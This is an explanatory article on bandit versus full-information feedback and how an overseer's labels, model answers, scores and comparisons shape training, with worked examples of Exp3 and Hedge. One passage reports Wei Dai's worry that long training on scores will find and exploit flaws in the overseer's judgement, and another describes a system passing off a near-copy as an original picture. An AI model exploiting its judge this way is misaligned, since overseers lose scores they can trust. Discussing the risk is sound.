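# Bandit and Full-Information Feedback in Training, and What Each Means for Supervising a System's Outputs

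## The two kinds of feedback

In machine learning, feedback is the information a system receives about the quality of its outputs. Learning theory distinguishes two basic kinds. After each attempt, full-information feedback shows how good every possible output would have been, while bandit feedback shows only how good the system's actual output was. The distinction matters to anyone who trains a system and is responsible for its outputs, because human judgement is slow and a judgement of one output may reveal little about the others.

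The *input* is whatever the system receives, such as a photograph or a question, and the *output* is what it returns. A *loss function* assigns a number to every possible output for an input, with lower numbers being better. Many papers instead use a *reward*, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing outputs, usually a probability distribution over outputs given the input. The *overseer* is the person, team or assisted process whose judgement defines which outputs are good, and a *score* is the overseer's evaluation of one particular output.

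### One round of learning

Suppose the input is a photograph of a fox and there are four possible labels: A for cat, B for dog, C for fox and D for wolf. The right label has loss 0 and a wrong one has loss 1, so the whole loss function for this photograph is a list of four numbers: 1, 1, 0, 1. The learner does not have the list. A round goes like this:

1. The learner receives the photograph.
2. Its policy gives the four labels probabilities, say 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the learner draws one label at random from them. It draws B.
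3. The learner incurs the loss of B, which is 1.
4. Feedback arrives.
5. The learner adjusts its policy and moves on to the next photograph.

The two settings differ only in step 4, where the message is "the answer is C" under full-information feedback and "B is wrong" under bandit feedback.

| Message | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Loss of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is C" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
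| "B is wrong" | unknown | 1 | unknown | unknown |

With the complete row, the learner can compute its policy's average loss exactly. Here it was 0.8, because the policy gave the right label a probability of only 0.2. The row also shows which label should get more probability. If the feedback is only "B is wrong", the learner can lower B's probability but has no information about which of the other three labels is right, so it must guess again the next time a similar picture comes up.

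When the learner guesses correctly, bandit feedback gives it as much information as full-information feedback. If it guesses C and is told "correct", it knows all four losses, since only one label can be right. Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari (2008), in *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction*, built a learning algorithm around correct guesses. With only two labels, a wrong guess also reveals every loss, and Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, note that the two settings are then identical. These inferences depend on exactly one label being correct. Daniely and Halbertal (2018), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, allow several correct labels at once, so a correct guess doesn't reveal whether the other labels are also correct.

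The name comes from "one-armed bandit," old slang for a slot machine, which has one lever and takes people's money. In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals and people learn, had a machine built with two levers, each with its own unknown pattern of payouts, and called it a two-armed bandit. A player who pulls the left lever sees what it pays, but not what the right lever would have paid. William Thompson had already written about this problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where a doctor sees how a patient fares on the treatment given but not how the patient would have fared on the alternatives.

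### Regret and exploration

Counting mistakes is a poor way to judge a learner, because some tasks are harder than others. Theorists use *regret* instead: the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice, or of the best rule in a given class, picked in hindsight. For rounds 1 to $T$, with inputs $x_t$, outputs $y_t$ and loss functions $\ell_t$,

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(y_t) \;-\; \min_{h \in H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(h(x_t)),$$

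where $H$ is the class of rules that the learner has to compete with. Say the learner labels 100 photographs, half of them of foxes, and makes 60 mistakes. Always answering C would have made 50 mistakes, so its regret against the best fixed label is 10. If $H$ also contains a rule that looks at the picture and errs only 5 times, the regret is 55. A regret figure therefore means little until one knows what $H$ contains. Under bandit feedback the learner often cannot even compute its own regret, since it never finds out what the alternatives would have cost.

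Bandit feedback also creates a problem that full-information feedback does not have. If the overseer in the example gives partial credit, then for a picture of a fox, "fox" might have loss 0, "wolf" 0.4, and "cat" and "dog" 1. A learner that has tried "cat", "dog" and "wolf" will find "wolf" much the best and may settle on it permanently. Further feedback won't correct it, because each "wolf" brings the same loss of 0.4 and no information about "fox". To escape, the learner must sometimes choose an output that looks worse than its current favourite, to learn what loss that output has. This is called *exploration*, and the learner incurs loss on the tries that turn out badly. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) contrasts a stock-picker, who can look up at the end of the day how every other stock did, with a website that shows a visitor one advertisement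 and never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on another. The stock-picker doesn't need to explore, because they can find out how a stock did without buying it.

### Next words and finished essays

Language models receive both kinds of feedback, at different stages of training. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. When it trains on existing text, the next token is already known. If "the fox ran into the" is followed by "forest", that determines the loss of every token in the vocabulary, as in the four-label example, because "forest" is right and the other 50,000 or so are wrong. A model answer, which the overseer writes for the learner to imitate, works the same way, but the loss measures only how well the learner matches that particular text, which is cruder than the overseer's opinion.

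If a model writes a whole essay and the overseer grades it 7 out of 10, the grade doesn't directly show whether the essay would have got an 8 without its second paragraph, or how any other essay the model could have written would have scored. It may provide some indirect information, since a neural network that changes in response to one essay will also change how it writes similar ones, but that is the learner's extrapolation and can be wrong.

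The contrast shows up in the objectives that *Select and Improve* (2026) sets out for the two stages. Supervised fine-tuning, which is training on model answers, maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the pairs of prompt $x$ and response $y$ come from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning maximises

$$\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y)],$$

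the average reward $R$ of responses that the model draws from its own policy. Nobody can compute that average exactly, because it runs over every possible response. In practice the trainer sees the reward only at the responses the model happened to write.

Exploration then depends on the model's own randomness. If a model produces a top-scoring response to some prompt with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average to produce one. If $p$ is 1 in 200, the overseer can expect to read 199 other responses first. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, average $1/p$ over prompts to measure how good a starting point a model is. They also prove that a basic training rule can push $p$ close to zero while the average reward is still rising.

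### Between the two ends

Plenty of real feedback fits neither description. *From Bandits to Experts* (Mannor and Shamir, 2011) represents these in-between cases by drawing each possible output as a point, with an arrow from one output to another whenever choosing the first reveals something about the reward of the second. In the four-label example, full information has sixteen arrows, from each label to every label including itself, while bandit feedback has only the four arrows that loop from a label back to itself. A drawing with a few more arrows than that represents a partial hint. If the overseer had said "B is wrong, and it is a wild animal", the learner would have ruled out A as well, leaving only C and D.

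Outputs made of several parts allow another kind of partial feedback. Devanur (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, uses the example of a driver choosing a route. A driver who learns only the total delay has bandit feedback, while one who learns the delay on each road along the route has semi-bandit feedback, and so knows something about every other route that shares a road. An overseer who marks an essay paragraph by paragraph gives much the same kind of feedback.

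The overseer can also score several attempts at the same prompt. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes current practice as a budget of $k$ responses per prompt. The model writes the responses, a checker scores each, and the trainer updates the model on the results. This reveals $k$ losses instead of one. If a task has only four possible labels, four distinct attempts would give full information, but no practical $k$ comes close to covering all the essays a model could write.

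Comparisons are harder to classify as bandit or full-information feedback. "This essay is better than that one" covers two outputs but doesn't give the loss of either. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the cost of human oversight, points out that an overseer can keep comparing outputs as the system improves, whereas a fixed scale needs constant readjustment once every output starts to earn a 9.

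Written criticism carries more information than a number. In an example from *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), one critic calls a response correct but redundant, and another calls a response compact but full of typos. Both remarks might become a score of 0.8, which wouldn't tell the model which fault to fix. The clearest example of how much such detail can help is a puzzle in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025), where the learner has to find a hidden chain of $L$ reasoning steps, each from a set of $S$ candidates. The paper measures difficulty as, roughly, the number of attempts in a row that could each still teach the learner something new. The last column gives this difficulty for five steps with ten candidates each, leaving out constant factors.

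| What the learner hears after an attempt | Difficulty grows like | Five steps, ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Where the first wrong step is | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole correct chain | a constant | 1 |

Most of the saving comes from a modest hint about where the first mistake is. The result assumes that the learner interprets the feedback correctly and that the feedback points to the truth on average. A hurried human critic may not meet the second condition. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models trained on critiques may learn to follow bad ones too.

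### Known, queryable and differentiable losses

Describing reinforcement learning as the method for losses that can't be differentiated, and supervised learning as the method for the rest, conflates three properties that don't always occur together in practice.

A loss is *known* if the learner has the rule for calculating it and can work out the loss of any output without asking anyone. It is *queryable* if someone can submit any output and get its loss back, which might take a second of computing to run a program's tests or an hour of an expert's time. A loss is *differentiable* if it changes smoothly as the output changes, so that the learner can use calculus to find how to change the output to reduce the loss.

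After the message "the answer is C", the loss in the four-label example is known but not differentiable in the output, because labels are discrete and the output can't move slightly from B toward C. This doesn't impede training, which needs the slope of the *average* loss with respect to the policy's probabilities. That average is 1 minus the probability of C, which is a smooth function of those probabilities.

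Conversely, a learner may get only bandit feedback even when the loss is differentiable. Devanur's notes cover problems in which the learner picks a point in a continuous space, such as a thermostat setting, and sees only the loss at that point. A room's discomfort may well vary smoothly with temperature, but a learner that receives only "at 19 degrees, discomfort is 3" can't tell the slope from that number.

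When text is scored, training can usually query the score of a response but not compute the score's gradient. *NeuroMAS* (2026), which trains groups of language models on rewards such as whether a program passes its tests, makes the standard point that text is discrete, so the reward cannot be differentiated through the tokens that the model samples. A reward model, which is trained to predict the overseer's scores, partly avoids this problem because its prediction changes smoothly with the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) uses this to improve a response in numerical form, turning it back into tokens only at the end. However, the gradient it follows is that of the reward model's prediction, and the overseer's own judgement can still only be queried.

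A trainer who knows the full loss function can always use it to give bandit feedback. Arbital's *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* observes that supervised learning fits a broad definition of reinforcement learning, since a dataset and a loss function are enough to define rewards. In the four-label example, the trainer would know that the answer is C but tell the learner only that B is wrong, which wastes information. Recovering the full loss from bandit feedback takes a query for every possible output, which is infeasible for essays.

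### Why scoring finished outputs is a contextual bandit problem

Reinforcement learning can involve long chains of decisions. In chess, each move changes the next position the player faces, and the result comes many moves later, so the learner has to work out which moves led to it. In much language-model training, by contrast, the model writes a complete response to a prompt, the overseer gives it one score, and the next prompt comes from a list that the response did not affect. *RAPID* (2025) describes this in standard terms, with the prompt as the state, the whole response as the action, and an episode that ends after one step. A bandit problem in which the learner sees an input, called the context, before choosing is a *contextual bandit* problem.

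Writing a text can be treated as a single decision or as a chain of decisions, one per token, with a reward of zero for every token except the last. The feedback is the same either way, because adding a token only lengthens the text, with no unknown effect on the world, and the overseer gives no feedback until the end. The distinction matters more for an agent that runs commands or holds a conversation, where each output changes the input the system receives next.

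Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, took the bandit description literally. They trained small language models on a single mathematics problem, with one attempt per round and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In about 200 rounds, a one-billion-parameter Llama model went from solving its problem roughly one time in ten to solving it every time. They acknowledge that their setting was easier than most in one respect, because a reward of 1 shows that no other answer would have scored higher. When an essay is marked 7, it remains unclear whether a different essay could have earned a 9.

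### When most outputs go unscored

The bandit setting still assumes that a score arrives in every round, but an overseer often cannot provide one. The apple-tasting problem, which Alon and colleagues discuss, is a closer match. A grower must either discard each apple or ship it to market. He tastes the apples he discards, and so learns whether they were rotten. He is also responsible for any rotten apples he ships, but never learns which they were. In a related problem, the learner can accept a fixed loss in any round to see all the losses, and otherwise sees none.

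Scores are also harder to reuse than labels. The label "fox" is correct for any model trained on that photograph. *Efficient feedback* points out that a score applies to an output from one particular learner, and as training changes the learner, its new outputs need new scores. The overseer's scores therefore don't build up into a lasting dataset as labels do. If a system answers a million requests a day and its overseer can read a thousand of the answers, how should supervision account for the 999,000 that nobody will ever score?

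## Deciding what to ask of the overseer

An overseer with time to look at only a thousand outputs a day can name the correct label, write a model answer, score the system's output, or say which of two outputs is better. They can also spend that time on a program that does the checking for them. These options differ in how much work they take, what they reveal about outputs that nobody looked at, and whether the next learner can reuse the data.

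### Labels and automatic checkers

Where a single correct label exists, asking for it usually gets the most information for the overseer's effort. The label fixes the loss of every possible output, as in the fox example. It often takes seconds to give, and any later model can train on it. A label is also a very short model answer. In *How common is imitation?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) points out that object recognition systems copy human labellers just as translation systems copy human translators. Copying does no harm with photographs, because a system that correctly labels a fox must give the same label as a competent labeller. But a sentence usually has several good translations, so a system can translate it well without matching the translator.

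Nearly all the work of using an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, is in writing it. After that, it can score any output of any learner with only some computing. The rule for chess fits on one line: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Nobody has a rule that short for identifying a good email, and a rule based on length and spelling would pass many bad ones.

Christiano argues for using a person instead because judging one action is easier than writing a fast rule that judges all of them. Anyone who had such a rule could apply it to the action, but someone who can judge an email may not know how to turn their standards into code. If an action is safe to carry out, the overseer can also let it happen and look at the short-term consequences before scoring it, for instance by running a program or seeing how a customer replied. The overseer has to predict consequences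 that take decades. For example, someone might want a system to advance basic science because it could one day improve cancer treatment. Training can't wait for the treatment, so the score can be no more accurate than the overseer's forecast.

A trained grader falls between a person and a written rule. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from professional work, includes a model trained to compare two pieces of work as an expert in the occupation would. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is small, but agreement with experts is a loose standard when they disagree with each other this often.

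### Model answers and single scores

Many tasks have neither a single right label nor a reliable checker. *Efficient feedback*, Christiano's essay on Arbital, gives the example of a system that answers questions in ordinary language. The most common approach is to collect a database of questions with answers written by people, then train the system to reproduce those answers.

His first complaint is that this ignores most of the structure of the task, since every answer unlike the human one counts as worthless. Suppose the question is why the Moon has phases, and the overseer has written a model answer. The numbers here are invented losses, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

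| Possible answer | Loss for imitation | Loss in the overseer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own text | 0 | 0 |
| The same explanation in other words | 1 | 0 |
| "I'm not sure" | 1 | 0.6 |
| "The Earth's shadow falls on it" | 1 | 1 |

The model answer gives a complete loss function, filling in the middle column for these four answers and every other text the system could write, but that loss measures imitation rather than quality, which is the real target. A score measures quality but fills in only one entry in the right-hand column. If the system wrote "I'm not sure" and the overseer gave it 0.6, the learner gets information about the quality of that answer, but nothing directly about the other three. Choosing between these two kinds of feedback is the central tradeoff in open-ended tasks.

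Real training is less crude than the middle column suggests, because a network that becomes more likely to write the overseer's text also becomes more likely to write similar texts. Christiano mentions two further fixes, rewarding answers that resemble the human one and storing several good answers for each question. He considers both very incomplete, and they need a lot of adjustment for each subject. A similarity measure that counts shared words could easily rank the wrong answer about the Earth's shadow above a correct explanation in unusual words.

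The database also forces the system to answer as a person would. The system won't learn to use stiff, formulaic language when that is the clearest way it can express something, or to do better than the human writers on questions it finds easy. It also won't learn to admit when it doesn't know a common-sense fact, because the people who wrote the answers all knew it.

Scoring can also cover situations that are rare in a database of human answers. In a long conversation with the system, users may ask clarifying questions that people rarely ask each other, or explain in great detail what the system just got wrong. The trainer can take questions from real conversations like these and have the overseer score the system's responses.

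Imitation can go badly when the learner is less able than its teacher. Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person who stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds in 95% of trials; in the other 5% the pile collapses. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If training rewards the robot for doing what the person does, slow stacking never matches and failing matches 5% of the time, so the robot earns the most reward by failing every time. Everybody would prefer a slow, successful stack, but the demonstrations never include one. An overseer who scored the robot's attempts could easily rate that stack above a collapse.

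Demonstrations also contain little about how to choose between imperfect outputs. If a person always builds a tower that is both tall and stable, watching them doesn't reveal which quality to give up when a robot can manage only one. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour, lacks this information too. For some tasks, a person can't write a useful model answer. *Efficient feedback* gives the example of training a system to explain its own behaviour, where the right explanation may depend on how that system works and may look nothing like one a human would give.

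Scores avoid these problems, but the overseer has to supply new ones for every learner, and sometimes several times during a single training run. Scoring can also be harder than producing the output. For example, a system asked for an original picture might copy an existing one with small changes. The system needs only one picture to do this, but to rule out copying, the overseer has to check the output against every picture the system might have seen. Christiano suggests letting the overseer see how the system made the picture. This works if the system looked up an existing picture, but it is much harder if the system memorised one during training.

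A trainer can get some of the benefits of scoring from example answers that already exist. DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), turns a handful of demonstrations into comparisons by treating each one as better than what the current learner writes. The learner's answers change during training, so the same few demonstrations keep producing new comparisons. Training on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for plain imitation. The assumption that the demonstrations are better becomes less reliable as the learner improves, and a learner that has overtaken the demonstrator will still have its better answers marked as worse.

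### What the overseer's time buys

Measurements only partly support the common assumption that judging work is much quicker than doing it, because a judge must first read whatever the work is about. The best breakdown comes from Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, who paid people both to write summaries and to compare model-written ones.

| Task | Writing a model answer | Judging outputs |
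|---|---|---|
| Summarise a passage of a book | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes for one comparison; 1.8 minutes each in sets of three |
| Summarise a whole book | over 13 hours | over 12 hours of reading, plus the judging |
| Do a professional task from GDPval | 404 minutes | 109 minutes |

Reading a passage took 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took another 4, and comparing two summaries took 1.5. Asking for a single comparison instead of a written summary therefore saved less than half the time. Asking for three comparisons on the same passage saved nearly as much again per comparison, because the person read the passage only once. Reusing one reading didn't work for written summaries, because a person who summarises the same passage several times in quick succession tends to write much the same thing.

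Judging a summary of a whole book takes almost as much work as writing one. To reduce this work, Wu and colleagues split each book into passages, had a model summarise them, and then had it summarise the summaries. At each level the overseer read only the text the model had been given, which reduced the work per judgement more than 50-fold. But the overseer can't detect some mistakes from that text alone. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The model took this for a marriage proposal, and only the rest of the chapter shows that it was an invitation to dance.

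The GDPval figures come from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which uses the time experts spent grading to estimate how long they would take to review a draft. Review takes 27% as long as doing the work, so an overseer who checks every output can get through at most 3.7 times as much work as one who does it themselves, even if the system produces drafts instantly.

Giving feedback can take physical effort as well as time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who taught a robot by moving it through the task by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for a separate group who only answered questions about which behaviour they preferred. Each group had 12 people.

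An overseer needs much more time to give reasons as well as a verdict. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute to judge an item and then nearly five minutes, on average, to talk through their reasoning. But the spoken reasons were also the most useful data for predicting how a given evaluator would judge.

Model answers can carry far more information than comparisons. Wu and colleagues estimate that a comparison provides less than one bit and a written summary potentially thousands. But many of those bits record the writer's choice of words, which the overseer may not care about. Once Wu and colleagues' model had learned from enough written summaries, further comparisons improved it more per hour than further summaries did.

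### Why comparisons help, and where they stop helping

People are unreliable at giving an output an absolute score. Christiano's example is an overseer who wants to know whether Alice should drink a cup of coffee. The overseer estimates how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks it and how happy she will be if she doesn't, then subtracts. Both estimates are large and vague, and the true difference is tiny, so the result is almost entirely noise.

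Suppose two emails are really worth 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, and the overseer scores each one separately, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, seven times the real difference, so the better email gets the higher score only about 56% of the time. If the overseer reads the emails side by side, errors caused by what they have in common, or by the overseer's mood that day, cancel out. If that cuts the standard deviation of the error in the difference to 0.2, the overseer will pick the better email about 84% of the time. This benefit depends on errors shrinking as the outputs become more alike, which the overseer would have to test on their own task.

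Ratings become unreliable when the outputs are close in quality. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people and an AI model rated responses presented as text and as speech. One person's rating picked the same winner as the whole panel on 76–78% of prompts where the AI ratings were furthest apart, and on 49–52% where they were closest. The paper suggests using the AI ratings to decide where people are needed, with two raters when the gap is wide and three otherwise.

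Comparisons may not always beat ratings. Wu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on ratings from 1 to 7 was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons. But their labellers gave those ratings while comparing summaries, so the ratings may have had some of the advantages of comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item, which puts both kinds of data on one scale. It identifies a simple setting in which splitting a fixed budget between the two works better than using it all on either one.

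Splitting the budget makes sense because a comparison leaves out something that an overseer usually needs to know. "This email is better than that one" is true of two terrible emails. It also leaves out the size of the difference, so a misplaced comma and a leaked password can count equally. Christiano therefore allows the comparison to be a number $C(a, a')$, positive if output $a$ is better than $a'$ and larger the greater the difference, with

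$$C(a, a') = -C(a', a).$$

*ResponseRank* (2025) lists several ways of getting such numbers from people. One is a slider from −1 to 1. Another is to sort outputs into good, acceptable and dangerous, then state how the steps compare, for example that the step from acceptable to dangerous is twice as large as the step from good to acceptable. These methods all require more from the overseer. ResponseRank instead infers preference strength from information recorded alongside the original judgement, so it can use existing datasets.

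Christiano suggests training on comparisons through a game between two agents. One proposes $a$ and the other proposes $a'$, and they receive $C(a, a')$ and $C(a', a)$ respectively. The rewards add up to zero, so each agent gains only by proposing something the overseer prefers to its rival's proposal. In practice the rival can be a copy of the learner, so the learner competes against better proposals as it improves.

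The game still has a stable solution when the overseer's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose the overseer prefers email A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by the same amount. No email is best, and no set of scores could reproduce those preferences, but in the stable solution each agent proposes each email a third of the time. If there were also an email D that lost to all three, neither agent would propose it. This guarantee is modest because it only rules out outputs that are clearly worse than some alternative the agents can come up with. If they can come up with only mediocre emails, the overseer will get one of those.

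Comparisons are harder to make when outputs have consequences. An overseer can read two essays, but can see the results of only one of two actions, since a person either drinks a coffee or doesn't. The overseer must guess what the other action would have led to, which brings back some of the noise that the comparison was meant to remove. Reinforcement learning already has to cope with noisy rewards, so this slows learning rather than preventing it. An old comparison between two texts stays true, but a later learner may write nothing like either of them. Most of the comparison's lasting value therefore comes through a reward model, which a trainer can fit to old comparisons and apply to new outputs.

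### If the overseer could write the answer

Scoring is easy to justify when the overseer can recognise a good output but can't produce one, but the case is less obvious when they can do both. In iterated amplification, Christiano's proposed training scheme, the overseer is a person working with many copies of the current model, and the next model learns from what this team does. This team should be able to write better answers than the learner. Wei Dai, who often criticised Christiano's essays in the comments, asked what reinforcement learning would then add to imitation. People usually choose reinforcement learning because nobody can demonstrate the task, because judging takes less effort than demonstrating, or because they want to beat the demonstrators, and he thought none of these reasons applied here.

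Christiano replied that developers who give up reinforcement learning will probably end up with weaker systems than those who use it, and that if it turns out to add nothing, nobody needs to worry about its dangers. Another commenter added that a learner with limited computing power may find an action the overseer approves of far more easily than it can reproduce the overseer's own behaviour. This applies to the block-stacking robot and to any learner whose overseer grows more capable with every round, since the learner will eventually be unable to copy what it is shown.

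The dispute continued under William_S's *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019). William_S expected imitation to be quicker when human data gives the learner a good start, because it then doesn't have to discover good answers by trial. He expected scores to be quicker when the human answers are poor or the learner can't reproduce them exactly, and he favoured combining the two. Dai warned that if the overseer's judgement has a flaw, long training on scores will eventually produce an output that exploits it, and the resulting high score will lead the learner to produce more like it. William_S agreed, but thought imitation had the same problem, since the imitated overseer might also search through many answers for the one that scores best. Dai wrote elsewhere that a search by the overseer is likely to be safer, because the overseer can adapt it to the situation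 and stop early.

Imitation is attractive here because a perfect copy of a person never does anything the person wouldn't do. The robot that fails every time shows that this isn't true of imperfect copies. Whether imperfect copies could be catastrophic is a separate question. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, including one by Christiano, and explain why they think each is mistaken.

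Dai's question is most compelling when the overseer can write answers quickly and the learner can copy them. Imitation then needs no exploration and gives the learner less opportunity to exploit a careless judge. Few overseers are in that position for long, either because good answers take hours to write or because the learner makes mistakes that no example answer addresses.

### A budget of 100 hours

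The figures in this example are invented. An advice service for tenants is training a system to answer questions about housing law, and it has 100 hours of a lawyer's time. The lawyer needs 20 minutes to write a model answer and 2 minutes to score one of the system's answers, so she can write 300 model answers or give 3,000 scores.

The system would learn from the 300 model answers what a good reply looks like, including which facts to ask for, when to cite a statute, and how to tell someone that they have no case. It can also learn things it would never have written by chance. If the service replaces its model next year, the answers will still be usable wherever the law hasn't changed. But the lawyer never sees the system's own replies. If it invents a deadline in 2% of them, nothing in the 300 answers marks this as a fault. The system may also pick up the lawyer's confident tone without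 the knowledge behind it.

With 3,000 scores on different questions, the lawyer would see about 60 invented deadlines and could mark each one down. The scores would also show whether the lawyer minds a plain "I don't know", and whether a short reply does as well as a long one. They are much less useful for answers the system rarely writes. If the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting an unusual defence to an eviction, and the lawyer scores ten attempts at that question, the chance that any of them contains the defence is only about 1%. Otherwise, all ten will get low scores, which won't identify what was missing. Once training has changed the system, many of the scores will be for replies it no longer gives.

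A sensible plan would start with model answers to the questions where the system never produces anything good, and spend the remaining hours on scores. Splitting the time evenly would produce 150 answers and 1,500 scores. How much of the time should go to scoring depends on the figure of 2 minutes per score, which is optimistic. In the example, scoring is ten times as fast as writing, but the GDPval experts were only 3.7 times as fast at grading as at doing the work. At that ratio, 100 hours of scoring would produce about 1,100 scores. If the lawyer has to look up the law for every reply and needs 15 minutes to score it, 100 hours would produce 400, and writing an answer would take only five minutes longer than scoring one.

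## Training on a full loss function and on single scores

The trainer needs a rule for turning the overseer's label, model answer or score into a change in the policy. A full loss function lets the trainer adjust every output directly. A single score covers only one output, so the rule has to estimate the other losses or do without them, which causes many of the difficulties of training on scores.

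### Hedge

The standard full-information rule is Hedge, also known as exponential weights, which dates from the early 1990s. The learner keeps a weight for each possible output and chooses outputs with probability proportional to weight. After each round it multiplies every output's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that output's loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a positive number that sets how strongly the learner reacts to one round. In terms of probabilities,

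$$p_{t+1}(a) = \frac{p_t(a)\,e^{-\eta \ell_t(a)}}{\sum_b p_t(b)\,e^{-\eta \ell_t(b)}}.$$

Suppose there are four outputs, each with probability 0.25, and $\eta = 1$. If their losses are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the multipliers are 0.82, 0.61, 0.41 and 0.55. Dividing by their sum, 2.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.34, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.23. After one round, the learner ranks all four outputs correctly.

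An output's weight depends only on its total loss so far and never reaches zero, so an output that starts badly can regain weight if the others do worse later. Like the stock-picker, Hedge doesn't need to explore. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), no other algorithm can guarantee substantially lower regret against the worst possible sequence of losses.

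### Next-word training

Hedge needs a separate weight for every output, which is impractical for a language model that meets a new context at almost every word. The model instead computes a number $z_v$, called a logit, for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If the next token in the text is $y$, the usual training loss is $-\log \pi_y$, the *cross-entropy*. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) sets out the derivative of the probabilities, from which it follows that a training step moves each logit in proportion to

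$$\mathbb{1}[v = y] - \pi_v,$$

where the first term is 1 for the right token and 0 for every other. With the fox photograph, the policy gave the labels probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third label was right. The third logit therefore gets a push of +0.8 and the others get −0.1, −0.6 and −0.1, so the wrong favourite falls most. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same formula pushes all 50,000 at once.

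Much of this detail never reaches the rest of the network, because the final layer compresses the gradient for the whole vocabulary into a much shorter list of numbers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) found that this compression significantly slows the training of a two-billion-parameter model and can make even trivial patterns hard to learn when the vocabulary is large.

### Estimating every loss from one score

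Under bandit feedback the learner sees one of the four losses, so it can't run Hedge directly. *Importance weighting* supplies stand-ins for the other three. If the learner has just produced output $A$, it sets

$$\hat\ell(a) = \begin{cases} \ell(a)/p(a) & \text{if } a = A,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In any one round these estimates are poor. Three outputs get an estimated loss of zero however bad they are, and the one that the learner produced gets an estimate that is too high. But output $a$ comes up with probability $p(a)$, so the errors cancel on average:

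$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\ell(a)] = p(a)\cdot\frac{\ell(a)}{p(a)} + (1-p(a))\cdot 0 = \ell(a).$$

An estimate whose average equals the true value is *unbiased*. The cost is variance. The average of the squared estimate is $p(a)\cdot(\ell(a)/p(a))^2 = \ell(a)^2/p(a)$, and subtracting the square of the mean gives

$$\text{Var}[\hat\ell(a)] = \ell(a)^2\left(\frac{1}{p(a)} - 1\right).$$

The estimate is noisiest for outputs that the learner rarely tries. For an output with loss 0.9, the standard deviation is about 1.6 if the learner produces that output in a quarter of rounds, and about 9 if it does so in one round in a hundred.

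Exp3 is Hedge run on these estimates. The name stands for exponential, exploration and exploitation. Suppose Exp3 produces the third output in the example above. Its estimated loss is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, so its weight is multiplied by $e^{-3.6}$, or about 0.027, and the other weights stay the same.

| Output | True loss | After Hedge | After Exp3 produces the third output | Exp3, averaged over the four possible draws |
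|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.344 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.330 | 0.247 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.171 | 0.009 | 0.235 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 0.231 | 0.330 | 0.242 |

The single score has nearly eliminated the third output, but it doesn't show which of the others is best. An unlucky draw can even make the best output less likely. If Exp3 had produced that output, the first of the four, it would have cut its probability from 0.25 to 0.13, because even a loss of 0.2 is higher than the estimated losses of zero for the other three. The last column shows that the ranking is correct on average.

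A learning rate of 1 exaggerates the effect. For 1,000 rounds and four outputs, the textbook's formula gives a rate of about 0.026 for Exp3. At that rate, the same score would lower the third output's probability only from 0.25 to 0.23. Hedge can use a rate twice as high, and the gap widens as the number of outputs grows.

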